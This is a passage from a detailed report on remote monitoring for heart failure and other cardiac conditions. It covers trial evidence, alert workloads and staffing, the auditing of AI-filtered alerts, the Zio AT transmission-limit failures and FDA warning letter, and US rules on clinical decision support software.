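| Dendale and colleagues' trial | 27 | Fewer |
| BEAT-HF | 26 | No fewer |
| Australian smartphone pilot | 7 | Fewer |

*Comparative Effectiveness of Complex Telemedicine Support in Prevention of Hospitalizations and Mortality* gives the figures for the 160-patient trial by Dendale and colleagues. The trial's patients set off about as many alerts as those in BEAT-HF, yet they had fewer repeat admissions. Around 27 alerts per patient therefore didn't rule out a benefit, but the table can't show that the number of alerts is irrelevant, because the trials defined alerts differently and the two successful ones were small.

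The workload was also modest. Tele-HF produced 29,163 alerts, or about 880 for each of its 33 practices, which is roughly one per working day over at least three years. In BEAT-HF, 18,531 readings crossed a limit over about 30 months, or roughly 20 a day for the whole call centre. The paper lists five nurses who worked on the follow-up. Kim and colleagues give no count of alerts for TIM-HF.

They also say that Tele-HF had no set procedure linking signals to responses. This is partly true because cardiologists chose the treatment themselves, but practices had to contact every patient with an alert. The coordinating centre checked every two or three weeks that practices had documented a response. Chaudhry and colleagues report that cardiologists changed medicines, advised patients on diet and arranged visits.

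Alarm fatigue may have caused the failure, because Tele-HF's practices did not record their responses systematically and neither paper reports how quickly staff reacted. But this missing information is not evidence that it did.

### Other explanations

Ong and colleagues wrote that changes in weight and symptoms may not give enough warning that heart failure is about to worsen. They cited work with implanted pressure sensors in which weight tracked the pressure inside the heart poorly. Kim and colleagues quote this passage but add that the warning is inadequate "without clinical context", a phrase that is not in the original sentence. Context can help a nurse interpret a weight gain, but no filter can detect worsening heart failure from weight readings that don't reflect it.

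Pressure sensors have had better results. Koehler and colleagues describe a trial in which all patients had a sensor in the artery to the lungs, but doctors used only half the patients' readings for the first six months. When doctors gained access to the other half's readings, heart failure admissions in that group fell by 48%. This figure compares the same patients before and after, so some of the fall may be recovery that would have happened anyway. The choice of measurement alone can't explain why TIM-HF2 succeeded, though, because its patients also sent their weight, and TIM-HF used several measurements and was neutral.

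Many patients sent data irregularly or not at all. In Tele-HF, 14% never used the system. Among those who did, the share calling at least three times a week fell from 90% in the first week to 55% in the last. In BEAT-HF, only 55% of patients sent data on more than half of the days in the first month. Clinicians can't act on readings they don't receive, so poor adherence probably reduced any benefit.

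Good adherence didn't guarantee success either. In TIM-HF, 81% of monitored patients sent at least 70% of their daily data. *Clinical Effects of Home Telemonitoring* describes a trial of 315 older US patients, all women or members of racial minorities, in which adherence reached 97%. Nurses phoned when a patient's weight crossed a limit, but the trial found no significant difference in cardiac deaths or heart failure readmissions. Comparing adherent patients with the others in a trial doesn't settle whether adherence helps, because people who are getting sicker may stop weighing themselves.

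The staff's authority explains the result of BEAT-HF better than those of Tele-HF and TIM-HF. BEAT-HF's nurses could advise patients to call a doctor or go to an emergency department, and they notified the patients' clinicians, but the service was not integrated with the practices that prescribed the medicines. The explanation fits Tele-HF less well, because the patients' own cardiologists handled the alerts and could change the treatment. It fits TIM-HF worst. According to *Telemonitoring for Chronic Heart Failure*, a history of the German programme, both TIM-HF and TIM-HF2 had a centre with heart failure specialists and nurses on duty at all hours, so round-the-clock physicians can't explain why the two trials' results differed.

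The clearest difference between TIM-HF and TIM-HF2 is patient selection. TIM-HF accepted stable patients whose last episode could have been two years earlier. A later analysis of its data suggested that monitoring helped people who had recently been in hospital and did not have major depression, and TIM-HF2 then enrolled patients of that kind. Patterns found by searching through subgroups are often due to chance, so it was right to test this one in a new trial. But patient selection doesn't explain the results of the American trials, whose patients had left hospital even more recently and were at much higher risk. About half of Tele-HF's patients were readmitted or died within six months.

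Chance may explain some of the contrast. TIM-HF had only 710 patients, and its 95% confidence interval for deaths ran from 0.67 to 1.41. That range includes TIM-HF2's 0.70, so TIM-HF could have missed a real benefit of the same size. BEAT-HF's interval also included 0.70, while Tele-HF's had a lower limit of 0.73, just above it. *Non-Invasive Telemonitoring in Heart Failure*, a review of 32 randomised trials with 13,294 patients, found inconsistent effects on deaths and heart failure readmissions, and a mostly neutral effect on readmissions overall.

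Alongside the alerts, the TIM-HF2 centre sorted patients by risk using blood tests and the daily readings, taught them about their illness, and worked with their family doctors and cardiologists. According to The Hospitalist, the programme did not rely on passively collecting the daily data. Regular contact with specialists might improve treatment even in weeks without an alert. DeVore, Majmudar and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Platform to Optimize Guideline-Directed Heart Failure Therapy*, note that fewer than one in three US patients whose hearts pump weakly receive the medicines that guidelines recommend.

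TIME-HF, a recent trial in India, points the same way. It randomly assigned 22 centres with 1,507 patients to either usual care or a model in which trained nurses worked closely with physicians and patients recorded warning signs in a phone app. EMJ's *Nurse Care Improves Heart Failure Outcomes* (2026) reports better outcomes under this model, but the trial can't separate the app's effect from the nurses' effect.

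The gain in TIM-HF2 faded after the programme stopped, as would be expected if continuing care had produced it. In the following year, 60 patients from the monitored group and 65 from the other group died, and days lost no longer differed significantly. Koehler and colleagues call this follow-up exploratory because it was too small for a firm answer. The gain may also have faded because monitoring kept some very frail people alive through the first year, which would make the monitored group look less healthy in the second.

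None of the four trials tested software triage, so TIM-HF2's success isn't evidence that such triage would save lives. Sentinel might let fewer staff run a similar service. That matters because *Telemedicine programme can prolong life for heart failure patients*, a British appraisal from NIHR Evidence, expected the German service to be expensive. The appraisal also found too little detail about usual care in Germany to predict the benefit in the UK.

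### Scores that combine several sensors

Sensors under the skin might give more warning than weight does. ALLEVIATE-HF, published in May 2026, tested a small implanted heart monitor whose software estimated the risk that heart failure would worsen. All 711 patients received the implant. Half had standard care, and *Algorithm Using LINQ Sensors for Evaluation And Treatment of Heart Failure (ALLEVIATE-HF)*, the trial's registry entry, specifies that their sensor data stayed hidden. This design separates the effect of acting on the alerts from the effect of having a device.

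When the software rated a patient in the other half as high risk, a central nursing team checked for reasons not to treat. If they found none, the patient took extra diuretics for four days under a plan agreed in advance. *Risk-Based Nurse-Managed Personalized Heart Failure Interventions* (Butler, Kahwash and colleagues, 2026) measured the result with a win ratio, which compares each treated patient with each control patient on the most serious outcome first, and moves to lesser outcomes such as symptoms and walking distance only if there is a tie. A ratio above 1 favours treatment. The ratio was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 1.01), so treated patients won about 79 comparisons for every 100 they lost. Adjusting for differences in symptom scores at the start raised the ratio to 1.02.

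Cardiovascular deaths and heart failure events were also more common in the treated group (hazard ratio 1.43, 95% confidence interval 0.95 to 2.15). Sensible Medicine's *Good Ideas Need to Pass Muster in the RCT* gives the counts as 133 in the treated group and 93 in the control group. The extra diuretics themselves looked safe, with three related serious adverse events in 931 courses.

Most alerts did not lead to prompt treatment. According to the American College of Cardiology's *ALLEVIATE-HF* (2026), patients received the extra diuretics within 14 days of only 31% of first alerts. In the treated group, 80 deaths or heart failure events followed a high-risk alert, and in 83% of these the patient had not received the diuretics within 14 days. The usual reasons for not giving them were a recent change in heart failure medicines or another illness that could make the patient's condition harder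 to interpret. In an accompanying editorial, Tariq Ahmad and Andrew Sauer concluded that "alerts are not treatment" and called for future trials to measure how fast staff respond, and how often and why they decide not to treat.

Butler and colleagues think the treatment plan may have been too cautious. Sensible Medicine's cardiologist replies that the reasons for failure don't matter and that nobody should pay for the devices for this purpose. Butler's explanation is a fair reason to run another trial, but it can account only for a lack of benefit, not for the treated patients having more events than the group without alerts. That excess may be chance, or it may reflect that more of the treated patients had already had a heart attack (24% compared with 16%).

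The score may also have missed many events. If the 80 events that followed an alert are among the 133 events, about 40% of events had no high-risk alert beforehand, and nurses could not have prevented those by responding to alerts faster.

An earlier phase of the same study shows how promising results can mislead when there is no control group. MedPath's *Safety data favor diuretic strategy triggered by cardiac monitoring alerts in HF* reported that the alert-triggered treatment resolved symptoms in 80% of symptomatic cases and that 93% of patients without symptoms stayed free of them. Those figures couldn't show how many patients would have done as well with no treatment.

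Boston Scientific's HeartLogic combines heart sounds, breathing, chest fluid, heart rate and activity into a score for people who already have an implanted defibrillator. In MultiSENSE, the 2017 study that validated it, the score detected 70% of heart failure events, with a median warning of 34 days. It also raised 1.47 alerts per patient-year that worsening heart failure did not explain. A clinic with 500 such patients would see about two of these alerts a day, which is few compared with most home monitoring.

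Automated alerts can help predict which patients will get worse, but they have not yet been shown to improve patients' health. *Results of the Precision Event Monitoring for Patients* (2025) found that people in a HeartLogic alert state in the weeks around a heart failure admission were more likely to be readmitted within 90 days. That could help a hospital choose whom to follow closely, but the study was observational. In *Heart Failure Diagnostic Alerts to Prompt Pharmacist Evaluation and Medication Optimization* (2026), a pharmacist at a Florida veterans' hospital followed up on the alerts for seven months. The main outcome was the number of times the pharmacist acted to improve treatment, not the number of admissions avoided. REM-HF, the largest trial of remote monitoring through implants in heart failure, found no significant difference from standard care, according to *Telemedicine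 in Cardiology*.

Wearables don't require an implant. The LINK-HF chest patch described earlier gave almost a week's warning, but 98% of the patients who tested it were men. Its successor, LINK-HF2, has a better design. According to MedPath's trial record, both groups wear the patch, but only one group's clinicians receive alerts. Tundra Space's *Continuous Wearable Monitoring Analytics to Improve Outcomes in Heart Failure* lists 176 participants, fewer than the 240 planned. If a third of the control group were readmitted to hospital, a trial of that size could reliably detect a benefit only if the alerts cut readmissions by about half.

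The strongest result for a wearable comes from an adhesive sensor that estimates chest fluid with radio waves. I.M. Matters' *Wearable sensor reduces heart failure rehospitalization, industry study finds* (2024) reports 38% fewer heart failure readmissions among recently discharged patients at 93 sites. The manufacturer funded the study, which Boehmer, Cremer and colleagues describe in *Impact of a Novel Wearable Sensor on Heart Failure Rehospitalization* as an open-label trial with concurrent controls. Clinicians therefore knew who was being monitored when they decided whom to admit. Controls from the same period are much better than old figures, but without random assignment the groups may have differed in ways nobody measured.

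Data from ordinary watches can also predict medical problems. UHN Research's *Smartwatches for Heart Health* describes TRUE-HF, a model that estimates a patient's fitness each day from Apple Watch data. A 10% drop in the estimate was associated with more than three times the risk of an unplanned medical event, which typically came about a week later. UHN's own account, *Smartwatches detect early heart failure risk*, adds that the pattern held in 193 Americans who wore a different brand of watch.

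A risk can triple and still be small. A patient with 1.3 hospital admissions a year, a typical figure for heart failure, has about a 2.5% chance of admission in any given week, and tripling that gives 7.5%. More than nine in ten such drops would pass without an admission that week, and a nurse would have to decide each time whether to change the treatment.

### A low admission rate with nothing to compare it with

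Cardiovascular Business reports that patients in the heart failure pilot, which used their own watches and phones, had 0.11 hospital admissions per patient-year, compared with historical Medicare rates of 0.87 to 2. The presenter, Afnan Tariq, said the benefit was clear from the numbers.

The rate corresponds to about 12 admissions over 108 patient-years. Chance alone can't explain the gap, since even 21 admissions would give a rate of only 0.19 per patient-year. But if the platform caused the whole difference, it prevented 87% to 95% of admissions. TIM-HF2, which had physicians on duty day and night, cut days lost by about 20%.

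The more likely explanation is that the two groups differed from the start. Everyone in the pilot owned a watch or a similar device, and the median patient wore it regularly enough to have data 98% of the time. People too sick to keep a device charged were unlikely to take part, and those who did were probably younger, richer, better organised and less ill than the average Medicare patient with heart failure.

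The historical rate also depends on when counting starts. Tele-HF's usual-care patients had all just left hospital, so their rate was high, at least 0.88 readmissions each in six months, or about 1.75 a year. In *Combined telemonitoring and telecoaching for heart failure improves outcome*, 6,065 patients in usual care had 1.33 admissions each a year. Neither study gave these patients remote monitoring, yet the Tele-HF rate was almost a third higher. Almost any programme will look effective if people enrolled in a calm period are compared with people in a crisis.

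Researchers can also miss admissions, because a single centre may not know that a patient went to another hospital. BEAT-HF checked California's statewide discharge records to find such admissions, and TIM-HF2 asked the patients' insurers.

A matched control group solves some of these problems. Hello Heart's *AI-Driven Heart Failure Management* (2026) compares 292 users of the company's programme to 292 people with similar records, and reports 47 fewer admissions per 100 participants. Matching can balance age, diagnoses and past costs, but not the motivation to sign up for a health app and keep using it. For scale, the 6,065 monitored patients in the larger telehealth comparison had 3.6 fewer admissions per 100 patient-years than patients receiving usual care, although heart failure admissions fell by 18%.

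The same doubt applies to the AI phone calls described earlier, because the study had only 40 patients in usual care and didn't assign patients at random. In *Conversational AI for remote monitoring in heart failure*, patients who received the calls improved by about 7 points on a 100-point symptom scale over a year. The calls led to 1,962 alerts and 648 actions. Medication changes made up 7.9% of the actions, and most of the rest were calls from a nurse.

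### Other heart conditions

The Australian smartphone pilot covered people with a broader range of cardiac disease and assigned them at random to monitoring (81 patients) or usual care (83). After 30 days, each group had 11 unplanned readmissions. Over about six months, the monitored group had 21 and the usual care group had 41. Readmissions for cardiovascular causes were also lower in the monitored group, at 11 compared with 25. Of the patients counted, 39% of the monitored group completed cardiac rehabilitation, compared with 18% in usual care, so the alerts may not explain all of the difference in readmissions.

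A hospital group in Leicester treated patients with atrial fibrillation at home on a "virtual ward" instead of in a hospital bed. Patients sent in ECGs, blood pressure, oxygen readings and answers about their symptoms, which specialists reviewed to decide on treatment. ICT&health's *Virtual wards offer alternative care for heart rhythm patients* (2026) reports similar emergency visits, readmissions and deaths over 30 days among 91 patients treated this way and 91 admitted to hospital. The virtual ward aims to match hospital care at lower cost, so finding no difference is a good result. But with only 91 people in each group, the study could miss a 50% higher readmission rate on the virtual ward.

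## Who answers the alerts, and who checks the AI?

A nursing team received the alerts in ALLEVIATE-HF, but most alerts still did not lead to prompt treatment. Many programmes have no such team. How much an alert helps a patient depends on who receives it, when they work and which treatments they are allowed to change.

### Four ways to staff a programme

In Tele-HF, alerts went to the patient's own cardiology practice, which dealt with them on weekdays. An alert from Friday evening could wait until Monday, but the cardiologist who read it could change the patient's medicines. The trial's coordinators checked that practices had responded. An ordinary clinic has no outside body to do this, so it has to check for unopened alerts itself.

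A central team can cover patients from many clinics for longer hours, but it may lack the authority to treat them, as the nurses in BEAT-HF did. TIM-HF2 instead had physicians on duty day and night, and the nurses in ALLEVIATE-HF worked from a treatment plan agreed in advance. When a central team passes an alert to the patient's doctor, each may assume the other is dealing with it.

Some clinics pay a company to do the first review, as 140 US clinics do with Octagos. iRhythm is another such company, which makes heart-monitoring patches and also reads their recordings. In its annual report for 2025, iRhythm describes its US centres as independent diagnostic testing facilities. This is a Medicare category for businesses outside hospitals and doctors' offices, where qualified technicians carry out tests under a physician's supervision. The technicians don't treat patients, so an urgent finding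 must pass to another organisation before anyone can act on it. For one of iRhythm's patches, the doctor who orders the monitor lists on a form the heart rhythms that call for immediate notification.

On a virtual ward, the hospital team that reads the data can also treat the patient, as the specialists in Leicester did. The team may still cover only part of the day, as in the Oxford study, where staff relied on a daily check of the dashboard.

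Few programmes publish response times. The heart failure protocol described earlier gives nurses 24 hours to deal with an alert. In the Australian smartphone pilot, the median response time was 5 hours but some responses took far longer, so reporting only the median can hide very long delays.

In *Unlocking opportunities to transform patient care*, an expert opinion with a co-author from the monitor manufacturer GE HealthCare, Cecconi, Hutanu and colleagues (2025) call for clear roles in handling data and acting on it. For example, a rule could have the software send any alert left unopened for two hours to a named second person and record that it did so. Without such a rule, no particular person is responsible for an alert in a shared inbox.

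### How many staff the work needs

The most specific staffing guidance covers pacemakers, defibrillators and implanted heart monitors. The Heart Rhythm Society and its sister societies in Europe, Asia-Pacific and Latin America published it in 2023. The societies expect clinical and non-clinical staff to share the work, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Global Cardiac EP Societies Release Consensus Statement* (2023).

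In Guideline Central's *Practical Management of the Remote Device Clinic*, the societies consider it reasonable for a clinic to have at least three full-time staff, clinical and administrative combined, per 1,000 patients. They grade the evidence for this number as limited. They recommend more strongly that staffing reflect the growing number of unscheduled transmissions, including alerts. They also recommend regular quality reviews, based only on expert opinion.

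Three people working 40 hours a week have about seven minutes a week for each of 1,000 patients. At that ratio, the 600-patient clinic that Katapadi and colleagues modelled would need 1.8 staff, or about 3,240 working hours a year. Non-actionable alerts would take about 30% of those hours without the AI filter and 12% with it.

The ratio of three staff per 1,000 patients doesn't carry over to patients who wear continuous sensors at home. Even with filtering, 50 patients like those in the Copenhagen study would set off about 250 alerts a day. If each alert took 11.3 minutes, the time measured for implant alerts, staff would need 47 hours a day to clear them. The ratio would provide only six hours of staff time a week for those 50 patients.

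### What wearables did to nurses' work in hospital

Hospital wards have more experience with continuous wearables than home programmes do. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (Shaw, Shaw and Janes, 2026) reviewed 67 studies from 19 countries. Of the 36 that examined nurses' workflow, 22 reported benefits, 11 mixed effects and 3 mostly negative ones. Shaw and colleagues conclude that wearables mainly redistributed work instead of reducing it. Nurses made fewer rounds to measure vital signs, but someone had to fit the devices, keep them charged and connected, and handle the alerts. Some hospitals moved some of the monitoring from the bedside to a central team.

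The benefits appeared mostly where the wearable replaced manual measurements and sent its readings straight to the patient's record. The wearable added work where nurses still had to take measurements by hand.

Estimates of the nursing time saved vary widely, from about 5 minutes per bed per day in one study (three hours across a 36-bed unit) to 50 to 58 minutes per patient per day in another. A set of manual measurements takes about 5 minutes, and nurses on general wards usually repeat it every four to six hours, which adds up to 20 to 30 minutes per patient per day. The larger saving is about twice that total, so it probably comes from patients who needed much closer monitoring.

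Alerts had mainly negative effects in 30 of the 48 hospital studies that examined them, positive effects in 14 and mixed effects in 4. In some hospitals, staff switched alarms off or avoided using them because of earlier alarm fatigue. The studies with good results had usually adjusted the alert limits, required abnormal readings to persist or averaged readings over time. These changes sometimes cut alerts by more than 90%. The Copenhagen researchers achieved a similar cut at home with the same kind of rule.

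Shaw and colleagues left out studies of home monitoring and did not grade the quality of the studies they included. Their selection numbers also don't add up, because they assessed 119 full reports and excluded 78, which leaves 41, not 67. Their counts are best read as rough estimates of how much research exists.

The findings about alerts probably apply at home, but the time savings mostly don't. A ward nurse saves time by no longer measuring by hand. Most patients at home had nobody measuring them several times a day, so each reading is extra work for the clinic. The exception is a hospital-at-home team that can make fewer visits because a patch takes the measurements. Patients at home also have to charge, fit and reconnect the device themselves, which they may not manage when ill.

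### What people review, and what they can't see

A programme with too few staff has to decide which data a person will look at. Suppose the software receives 1,000 readings a day, raises alerts for 100 and dismisses 900. A nurse closes 80 of the alerts and escalates 20 to a physician. Kim and colleagues' clinicians took a median of 7 to 28 seconds to grade a reading from a prepared summary. At that speed, the choices would be:

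| What people review | Items a day | Time to read them | Software errors they could find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every reading | 1,000 | 2 to 8 hours | False alerts and missed cases |
| Every alert | 100 | 12 to 47 minutes | False alerts |
| Only escalated alerts | 20 | 2 to 9 minutes | False alerts that got past the nurse |
| Every alert, plus 30 random dismissed readings | 130 | 15 to 61 minutes | False alerts, and an estimate of missed cases |

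Having people review everything doesn't guarantee safety either. In Johnson's ECG study, technicians were responsible for whole recordings and still missed far more critical arrhythmias than the AI did.

Nurses who review only the alerts don't see the readings that the software dismissed. Two programmes could each raise 100 alerts, 64 of them correct, while one missed 2 patients who needed help and the other missed 40. Their sensitivities would be 97% and 62%, but the nurses would see the same number of alerts and the same share of correct ones. If an update made the software miss more cases, the nurses' list would get shorter, and they might well take that for an improvement.

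Companies that sell filters tend to talk about the alerts that get through. Hodson quotes Implicity's chief executive, Arnaud Rosier, as saying a clinician can trust that "the alert reaching them is one worth acting on". Even if that is always true, it gives no information about the alerts the filter removed.

### Sampling the dismissed readings

Checking a random sample of dismissed readings can put an upper limit on the number of missed cases. If a share *p* of all dismissed readings are misses, the chance that 3,000 random ones include none is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1 in 1,000. So if reviewers find no misses in 3,000 readings, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,000. Finding one miss would raise the limit to about 1 in 630, and two would raise it to about 1 in 480.

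At 30 readings a day, the programme in the table would need 100 days to reach 3,000. With 900 readings dismissed each day, a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 would still allow about 330 misses a year. Whether that is acceptable depends on what is missed, since a slightly raised blood pressure can usually wait until the next day's reading but a long pause in the heartbeat can't.

The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every miss they see. If they catch 70% of misses, finding none in a sample of 3,000 shows only that the rate is below about 1 in 700. The clinicians in Kim and colleagues' study often disagreed with their own earlier grades, so perfect detection is unlikely. Reviewers who know that the software dismissed a reading may also tend to agree with the software, a form of automation bias. A programme can reduce this bias by mixing dismissed readings with alerts and hiding the software's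 decision.

The readings must also be drawn at random from many patients, since 3,000 readings from 30 stable people are mostly the same 30 answers repeated. A smaller group can have a problem even when the overall result is good. If a tenth of the sample comes from patients with darker skin, finding no misses in those 300 readings shows only that their miss rate is below 1%. If an oximeter displays 95% when the true oxygen level is 90%, a reviewer who sees only the displayed number will agree with the software. Finding that error takes a separate blood test or a look at what later happened to the patient.

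Reddy and colleagues want a study of clinicians' accuracy. It would also need to sample the recordings the filter dismissed, because otherwise it would measure accuracy only on the alerts the filter let through.

### The Zio AT: alerts that never reached anyone

Sampling can't find an episode that the software flagged but never delivered. This happened with iRhythm's Zio AT, a chest patch that patients wear for up to 14 days. According to the FDA's clearance summary (2024), the patch records the ECG continuously and sends possible arrhythmias by Bluetooth to a small gateway, which forwards them over the mobile network to iRhythm's software. After the patient returns the patch, the monitoring centre analyses the whole recording and sends a final report.

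iRhythm's device could transmit only 100 episodes that the patient marked by pressing a button and 500 that the software detected (about 36 a day over two weeks). Once it reached either limit, it stopped sending episodes of that kind. The FDA's *Warning Letter* (2023) to iRhythm criticised the company for not explaining the limit in the instructions for doctors and for not telling patients about it. Patients with frequent episodes would reach the limit soonest, so it was likely to cut off some of the people who most needed monitoring.

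Patients had no way to notice because the patch and gateway didn't flash or make noise after reaching the limit. The patient manual, quoted in the FDA's inspection record (2022), explained that they also don't flash or make noise when they work normally.

Inspectors found 28 complaints since June 2019 about episodes that required notifying the doctor but went unreported while the patient wore the device. One patient had 32 minutes of ventricular tachycardia and lost consciousness, and the report came a week later. Another patient died after ventricular tachycardia and then ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart stops pumping. The doctor had asked to be notified of these rhythms immediately but was notified eight days after the death.

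The warning letter refers to two deaths in total. iRhythm reported them to the FDA about 11 and 13 months after learning of them, although the deadline was 30 days. A prompt alert might not have saved either patient, because cardiac arrest kills within minutes and a message to a doctor's office doesn't bring an ambulance. Delayed alerts probably mattered more for patients who survived an episode and could have been treated before the next one. The 28 complaints can't show how often the limit cut off important episodes, since they include only cases that somebody noticed and reported.

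A second fault affected patients whose registration was incomplete. iRhythm's system collected their ECGs, but nobody could read them. Some reports were waiting for billing or insurance details. Inspectors confirmed 39 cases, and the FDA wrote that the company had known about the problem since 2017. iRhythm replied that Medicare billing rules required the registration information.

A more accurate detection model would not have prevented either failure. The evidence appeared in the final report because the patch kept the whole recording, including episodes that had never been transmitted. A device that stores only what it sends would have had no record of those episodes.

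iRhythm also had earlier warnings from its own system, which automatically opened a ticket when a gateway had been out of contact for 4 or 24 hours. The company told inspectors that it did not review these tickets because it did not consider them a problem. Every morning, a monitoring programme could list the patients whose devices have sent nothing. It could also periodically send a simulated episode through the whole alert path and measure how long a person takes to open it.

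iRhythm began notifying doctors about the registration problem in September 2022, and a recall listed by the FDA changed the device's written instructions to cover both faults. Inspectors returned in July 2024 and issued another list of observations, according to the record from the FDA (2024). In October 2024, the agency cleared a modified Zio AT in two steps. MedTech Dive reports that the device had stayed on the market and that the second clearance covered design changes and new labelling. That clearance rested on laboratory tests with no clinical testing, and the device is still not intended for critical care patients.

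The warning letter was still open at the end of April 2026, according to MarketBeat (2026). Investors had also sued iRhythm over its statements about the device. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of (I) Pendency of Class Action and Proposed Settlement* describes a $45 million settlement that would pay shareholders, not patients. The court preliminarily approved it in July 2026 and set a final hearing for 5 November. iRhythm denies wrongdoing and has argued that it publicly disclosed the limits by November 2022 and that doctors understood them.

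### Checks after an update, or a change of patients or devices

The warning letter also criticised iRhythm for changing the Zio AT's algorithm in September 2019 without seeking new clearance. The company had judged that the change would not significantly affect any clinical outcome. The FDA objected that such a change could cause the device to miss arrhythmias or detect false ones, and that the company needed data from patients to show that performance had not declined. Manufacturers first decide for themselves whether a change needs clearance, and the FDA can overrule them later. In this case, the letter came more than three and a half years after the change.

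One way to check an update is to run the old and new versions on the same stored signals. If they disagree on 400 of 100,000 recordings, experts need to read only those 400 to see what the new version has gained and lost. This comparison can't reveal cases that both versions miss, so experts still need to read a random sample. They also need to start a new sample after the update, because 3,000 error-free readings from the old version don't prove that the new one is accurate.

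Accuracy can also fall when nobody has changed the software, a problem engineers call drift. A programme may enrol sicker patients, or a new watch may lose less data overnight than the one used to train the model. Direct measurements of drift in home monitoring are scarce, but other findings suggest that location and equipment matter. When the four Scottish hospitals switched on the same filter, alerts fell overall but rose at one of them. Hodson reports that Implicity's new filter works on monitors from all four major manufacturers. Kamsani and colleagues found large differences in accuracy between those manufacturers' monitors, so a clinic should check a separate sample of the alerts the filter dismisses for each manufacturer.

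A clinic can also track the share of alerts that turn out to be correct, but this share is unreliable in small batches. If 64 of 100 alerts are correct in one batch, the number in the next 100 would have to fall to about 50 before chance couldn't easily explain the drop. Even a real fall may not mean the model has got worse, because the share also drops when fewer readings need action. The sample of dismissed readings helps tell these cases apart, because it should contain fewer misses if patients are healthier and more if the model is failing.

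These checks will matter more as people review less. MarketBeat reports that iRhythm has submitted a new AI to the FDA and expects it to cut technicians' review time by about half. Replacing the underlying model is also an update for systems built on a general language model, such as Sentinel. Sentinel's answers sometimes varied between runs of the same model, so a team comparing two models would need to run each several times to tell a real difference from that variation.

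## What do device law, AI law and payment rules require?

The FDA could send iRhythm a warning letter because the Zio AT is a medical device. Some software that handles patients' data is not a device, and companies can sell it without FDA review. In the United States, device status also affects whether a product has to show clinicians the basis for its advice.

### When software counts as a medical device in the US

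In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress took some software that supports clinicians' decisions out of the legal definition of a device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out how the agency now interprets that exemption. The guidance isn't binding, but it shows which products the FDA intends to regulate. To be exempt, software must meet all four criteria:

1. Signal: it does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from a measuring system such as ECG electrodes.
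2. Information: it displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as test results, symptoms or clinical guidelines.
3. Recommendation: it gives recommendations to a health professional without directing or replacing their judgement. Software that advises patients is a device.
4. Review: it lets the professional review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

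Most continuous monitoring fails the signal criterion. The FDA defines a pattern as multiple, sequential or repeated measurements, such as an ECG trace or a series of glucose sensor readings. A single blood pressure result of 120/80 from a legally marketed cuff is ordinary medical information. The agency accepts a continuum between the two, and several of its examples come from remote monitoring.

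| What the software does | Medical device? | Criteria it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests follow-up options from the average daily steps of a patient with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | No, if the clinician can review the basis | None |
| Predicts heart failure admissions from daily heart rate, oxygen and blood pressure | Yes | Recommendation, review |
| Alerts a clinician to deterioration using hourly oxygen and heart rate | Yes | All four |
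| Checks glucose sensor readings every 30 minutes and notifies the clinician of possible low glucose | Yes | All four |
| Finds a possible irregular rhythm in five successive gaps between heartbeats and recommends more tests | Yes | Signal, information, recommendation |

In these examples, daily readings pass the signal criterion and hourly readings fail it. The examples don't show whether readings taken four times a day would pass.

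Software for urgent decisions fails the review criterion even if it uses only single readings. The FDA reasons that a clinician who must act quickly has too little time to review the basis for a recommendation, and that automation bias grows under time pressure. Sentinel starts from single readings, so it might pass the first two criteria. But its emergency level calls for contact within 60 minutes, so it would probably count as a device.

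The guidance doesn't make clear how soon a predicted event must be to count as urgent. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules for software that estimates a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. It will regulate the same software as a device if the software predicts an event in the next 24 hours. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), who advise device companies, point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that nobody can tell which time frames between these are acceptable. The heart failure example in the table gives no time frame, so the developer of a score that predicts admission a month ahead has little basis for judging whether the FDA will regulate it.

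### An explanation rule that most monitors fall outside

The FDA recommends that developers meet the review criterion by describing in plain language what data the software needs, how it reaches a recommendation, what data they built it on and how it performed in validation. It also recommends that the output show relevant facts about the patient and any missing, corrupted or unexpected inputs. In the step-count example, the software compares the patient's steps with those of similar patients and reports how many days of data are missing. In another example, the FDA calls software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram a device, partly because it does not show which variables most influenced the suggestion.

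A remote nurse could use this kind of information, particularly the note about missing days. But the FDA recommends it as a way to qualify for an exemption, and software that analyses a continuous signal can't qualify, whatever it discloses. The developer of an ECG monitor therefore gains nothing under this provision by explaining each alert, and doesn't violate it by giving no reasons. The exemption encourages developers to explain slow tools that use a few readings, where the reasons are often easy to see anyway, but not most continuous monitors.

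This division is defensible. The law relies on clinicians to check the advice if they have time, and otherwise on the regulator to check the product before sale. The experiments on explanations support part of this reasoning, because clinicians often failed to notice a faulty model even when an explanation showed the fault. But the defence depends on how thoroughly the regulator checks the product, and the FDA cleared the modified Zio AT without any clinical testing.

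*Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, by the law firm Cooley, criticises the FDA's reasoning about urgency. It objects that doctors make urgent decisions all the time, and that the FDA supports its concern with only a 2004 aeronautics paper. The FDA could have cited better evidence for automation bias itself, such as the experiments with radiologists and hospital clinicians described earlier. Those experiments didn't test whether urgency makes the bias worse, so Cooley's objection is stronger on that point.

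Other critics think the 2026 guidance is too lax. The 2022 version treated any risk score for a specific disease as a device function. The new version drops that statement and says the FDA won't enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Gonzalez and Newberger note that the FDA made these changes without asking for public comment, and they question whether it has put innovation ahead of patient safety. But they welcome the less demanding disclosure advice, which helps companies with complex or proprietary algorithms. FDA Commissioner Marty Makary said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". Another law firm, Honigman, argues in *FDA's Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies* that the changes add some flexibility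 but are not a wholesale revision.

The changes matter little for most monitoring software. FDA officials Faruq and Deoras (2026) explain in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* that urgency no longer counts under the recommendation criterion but still counts under the review criterion. Software must meet all four criteria to fall outside the device definition, so software for urgent decisions remains a device.

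### What the FDA expects of AI devices

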